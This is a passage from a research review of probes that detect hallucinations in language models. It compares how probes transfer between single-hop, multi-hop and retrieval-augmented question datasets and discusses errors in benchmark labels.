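| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

When the model isn't given paragraphs to read, a probe can predict errors fairly well before the model answers. It must be estimating how likely the model is to get such a question right, which may be low if, for instance, the question is about someone obscure. Reading the answer adds only 0.05 to 0.10 to the probe's score. A probe trained this way on multi-hop questions may therefore learn to predict errors without checking any of the model's inferences.

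When the model is given the paragraphs, a probe can detect much less from the end of the question, and reading the answer adds 0.12 to 0.24. The probe then depends mainly on something that happens while the model answers, which could be a sign that the evidence doesn't fit or only uncertainty about which name to pick. Either way, supplying evidence changes what a probe can use, even when the questions and the number of hops stay the same.

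Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, studied how to predict hallucinations before the model answers, using SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and HotpotQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were wrong, so three wrong answers gave a target of 0.3. This gives the probe more information than marking a single answer right or wrong.

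On SQuAD, the AUROC of Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best early method was on average 4.3% below that of the best method that could see the answer. On HotpotQA, it was 6.6% below. They suggest that as reasoning gets more complex, more of the model's uncertainty arises while it is answering. One would expect the larger gap on HotpotQA if multi-hop answers more often go wrong partway through, but the difference between the two gaps is small and the datasets differ in other ways too.

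### Four datasets of equal size

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful transfer matrix for testing the hypothesis. It covers HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD2 (the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions) and the question answering part of HaluEval. Each dataset supplied 10,000 examples, half of them hallucinations, so neither the amount of data nor the proportion of hallucinations can explain a difference between training sets. Few comparisons of fine-tuned detectors controlled for both.

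Their probe doesn't use the hidden states directly. At every layer, TriLens takes three lists of numbers: the output of the attention step, which carries over information from earlier text, the output of the feed-forward step, which researchers associate with memorised facts, and the running total of everything so far. It converts each list into probabilities for the next token and computes their entropy,

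*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely. The probe uses three entropies per layer, which gives it 84 to 126 numbers, depending on the model. Because all of these numbers measure uncertainty, TriLens has no direct access to the content of the evidence and can detect a failed inference only if the failure makes the model less certain.

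Yang and colleagues report the average transfer score for three of the four training sets and an overall mean of 0.848. The four averages must therefore add up to 3.392, which leaves about 0.844 for HotpotQA.

The last column of the table corrects for the problem with row averages. The correction assumes that each score is the sum of a training-set effect and a test-set effect. It estimates how easy a test set is from the AUROC of probes trained on that same dataset, averaged over three language models. By this measure, HotpotQA is the easiest test (0.937) and TriviaQA the hardest (0.869).

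| Trained on | Hops | Evidence supplied | Average on the other three | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | one | yes | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| HaluEval | mostly two | yes | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| HotpotQA | mostly two | yes | about 0.844 | 0.853 |
| TriviaQA | mostly one | no | 0.826 | 0.813 |

The best and worst training sets are both single-hop. The corrected averages of the three that supply evidence differ by 0.012, with the single-hop set slightly ahead. TriviaQA is the worst, perhaps because its examples have no evidence and those in the other three test sets do. Comparing only TriviaQA with HotpotQA would have made multi-hop questions look better for training, but HotpotQA's advantage might come from the paragraphs it supplies.

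The correction is rough, and the paper's text doesn't name the language model used to produce the matrix. Still, nothing here suggests that training a probe on multi-hop questions makes it transfer better.

### Whether unanswerable questions explain SQuAD2's lead

SQuAD2 is the only one of the four datasets with unanswerable questions. A probe trained on these questions can learn what a model's hidden states look like when evidence is missing. Shan and colleagues expect this benefit from MuSiQue's contrast questions, but SQuAD2's single-hop questions would also provide it.

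However, HaluEval has no such questions and does almost as well. Both SQuAD2 and HaluEval came with labelled positive and negative examples, whereas Yang and colleagues had to construct examples for HotpotQA and TriviaQA. How researchers make the examples could therefore matter as much as missing evidence. Training one probe on SQuAD2 and another on the original SQuAD with false answers added would help separate the two explanations.

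Another result suggests that how the examples were made matters. Yang and colleagues measured which single layer best separates hallucinations from correct answers when a detector uses only the entropy of the running total. In all three language models, the best layer for both HotpotQA and TriviaQA was the last or second to last. For SQuAD2 and HaluEval it was earlier, such as the eleventh and twelfth of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, so the best layers for those two datasets should have matched if the number of hops decided where the signal appears.

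The choice of detector mattered much more than the choice of training data. On the same transfer tests, ICR Probe, which tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, averaged 0.738, and SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states directly, averaged 0.678. TriLens scored 0.11 higher than ICR Probe, while its scores with its best and worst training sets differed by only 0.037.

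Even the ranking of detectors may not hold in another study. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same dataset, ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in 10 of 12 comparisons. Li and colleagues also trained detectors separately on each dataset in OpenHalDet, but there SAPLMA beat ICR Probe by 14 to 20 points on question answering. One likely reason is that the language models in OpenHalDet wrote their own answers, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied the answers and recorded how the model processed them. A model may show uncertainty when it processes a wrong answer that it would never have written.

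### From short answers to long responses

SQuAD, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue all have short reference answers, but people mostly want to check longer text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested how much this difference matters. Their probes score each token to detect made-up names, dates and citations. To label long responses, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation. They counted an item as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or couldn't confirm it.

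One experiment compared probes trained on short answers to TriviaQA questions with probes trained on long responses to requests from LongFact. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on long responses scored less than 0.05 below the others. On long responses, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below the others, and training on more short answers didn't close the gap.

Changing the subject of the questions seems to affect detectors less than changing the length of the responses. Obeso and colleagues trained simple probes on a mixture of long responses and TriviaQA answers. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.87 on medical questions from HealthBench, which was not in the training data, and this was no worse than their 0.85 to 0.87 on LongFact.

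This suggests a problem for any detector trained on question datasets in their original form, because adding hops to the questions doesn't make the answers more like a report or summary. But no probe in this experiment was trained on short multi-hop answers, so those answers might transfer better than TriviaQA's.

Some errors that multi-hop questions test for would also be hard for these probes to catch. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements wrongly connect real things, so they contain no invented name to detect. An example is the false claim that Metallica collaborated with the Berlin Philharmonic, both of which exist.

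### Transfer to and from retrieval-augmented output

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses probes to detect unsupported statements instead of wrong answers. A second language model, the observer, reads the evidence, the question and the finished response. The probe uses the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response. This also works for responses from closed models such as GPT-4, because the probe needs only the observer's hidden states.

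They trained probes for four observers on RAGTruth and tested them on RAGTruth and HaluEval. The ranges below cover the four observers.

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not in the dataset | 0.682–0.804 |

The probes were trained on RAGTruth's everyday questions, each with three short passages, but did very well on HaluEval's mostly multi-hop questions. For three of the four observers, they scored even higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. So a probe can handle answers to multi-hop questions without being trained on a multi-hop dataset.

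It may not have followed the chains, however, because Chundru and Biswas's detector hardly needed the evidence to spot HaluEval's false answers. A shared task doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the probes transferred badly between the two datasets even though both include summaries.

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from question datasets to RAGTruth. They trained four probes on answers to questions asked without evidence, labelling each answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer. One probe was trained on 100,000 of these answers and the other three on 428,619, compared with 15,090 examples in RAGTruth's training set.

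| Observer | Trained on answers without evidence | Trained on RAGTruth, same number of inputs | Trained on RAGTruth, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.642 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.888 |

The final version compresses the hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting the probe, which reduces overfitting. The probes in the first and middle columns skip this step, so comparing those two columns is fairer. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that the two sets of probes still differ in more than their training data. For example, they read different layers, and the observers in the first column ran at lower numerical precision.

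The scores in the first column overstate how well the probes detect hallucinations. Data-to-text responses contain hallucinations far more often than the others, so a detector can score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task. On the test-set counts given earlier, a detector that ranked all data-to-text responses as most likely to contain hallucinations, followed by all summaries and then all answers to questions, would have an AUROC of about 0.73. None of the probes trained without evidence reached that. Whether a model knows an answer from memory seems to be a poor guide to whether a passage supports a response, so adding hops to questions asked without evidence is unlikely to help much in detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented output.

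The RAGTruth probes seem to depend on the response itself. In a smaller comparison on 5,000 training examples, probes that read the position just before the response scored 0.52, close to chance, while probes that averaged over the response scored 0.73 to 0.80. RAGTruth has responses from six models to each prompt, so the prompt alone can't identify the bad ones. Still, 0.52 is surprisingly low, because the task can be identified from the prompt.

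### When transfer fails almost completely

A high average like the one in TriLens may only reflect how similar the datasets are. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used three less similar datasets: TriviaQA, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems that models solve step by step) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They trained on two and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. They tested an ordinary probe and their own method, PEP, which also trains a few extra inputs to the language model.

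| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the answers and typical errors differ too much between datasets for detectors to transfer well. Training on two datasets instead of one didn't overcome this.

Probes trained on other data can transfer to mathematics. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long responses and trivia answers, then tested them on MATH, a set of math problems. The probes scored 0.845 for the smaller of two Llama models and 0.864 for the larger. For the smaller model, measuring how much several sampled answers disagreed worked slightly better (0.852) and needs no training data. The probe may again have detected the model's uncertainty about the solution without finding the faulty step.

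### Errors in the labels

Researchers usually label the answers in probe studies automatically. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable this is in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three open models answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A human annotator marked each of the 900 answers as factually correct or hallucinated. A second annotator agreed on 90.3% of a sample of 300 answers.

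Automatic methods did much worse. Even with a tuned threshold, labels based on ROUGE-L, a common measure of the words an answer shares with the reference, differed from the annotator's on 24% to 31% of the answers, depending on the model. An inference model that tested whether the reference answer implied the whole response wrongly flagged 94% of the correct answers, because a short reference such as "Paris" can't imply the other details in a response, even when they're true.

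Language models used as judges make a similar mistake if the prompt tells them to reject anything missing from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues compared such a prompt with one that tells the judge to reject only contradictions and false details. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-5-mini's labels and the annotator's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

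| Model that answered | HotpotQA, strict prompt | HotpotQA, factual prompt | TriviaQA, strict prompt | TriviaQA, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.714 | 0.821 | 0.448 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.583 | 0.711 | 0.543 | 0.821 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.151 | 0.564 | 0.041 | 0.597 |

With the strict prompt, the labels are better on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA for all three models. A probe trained on HotpotQA could therefore beat one trained on TriviaQA only because its training labels were better. With the factual prompt, the labels are better on TriviaQA for two of the three models, so the choice of prompt could reverse which probe does better.

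The share of hallucinations also differed, at 72.3% on HotpotQA and 30.3% on TriviaQA. Unless researchers balance hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples, as Yang and colleagues did, switching from single-hop to multi-hop questions changes the proportion of each in the training data as well as the number of hops.

Random errors in the test labels pull every score towards 0.5. If the classes are balanced and a share *e* of the labels in each is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to score

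0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5).

A true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.675 if 25% are wrong. Random errors don't change the order of scores within a column of a transfer matrix, because they shrink each score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor.

Systematic errors can be more misleading. Long answers share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference, so word matching tends to mark them as wrong. If researchers label both HotpotQA and TriviaQA this way, a probe could learn to flag long answers on one dataset and score well on the other by doing the same. The matrix would then show good transfer between single-hop and multi-hop questions, even though the probe had learned only a bias in the labels.
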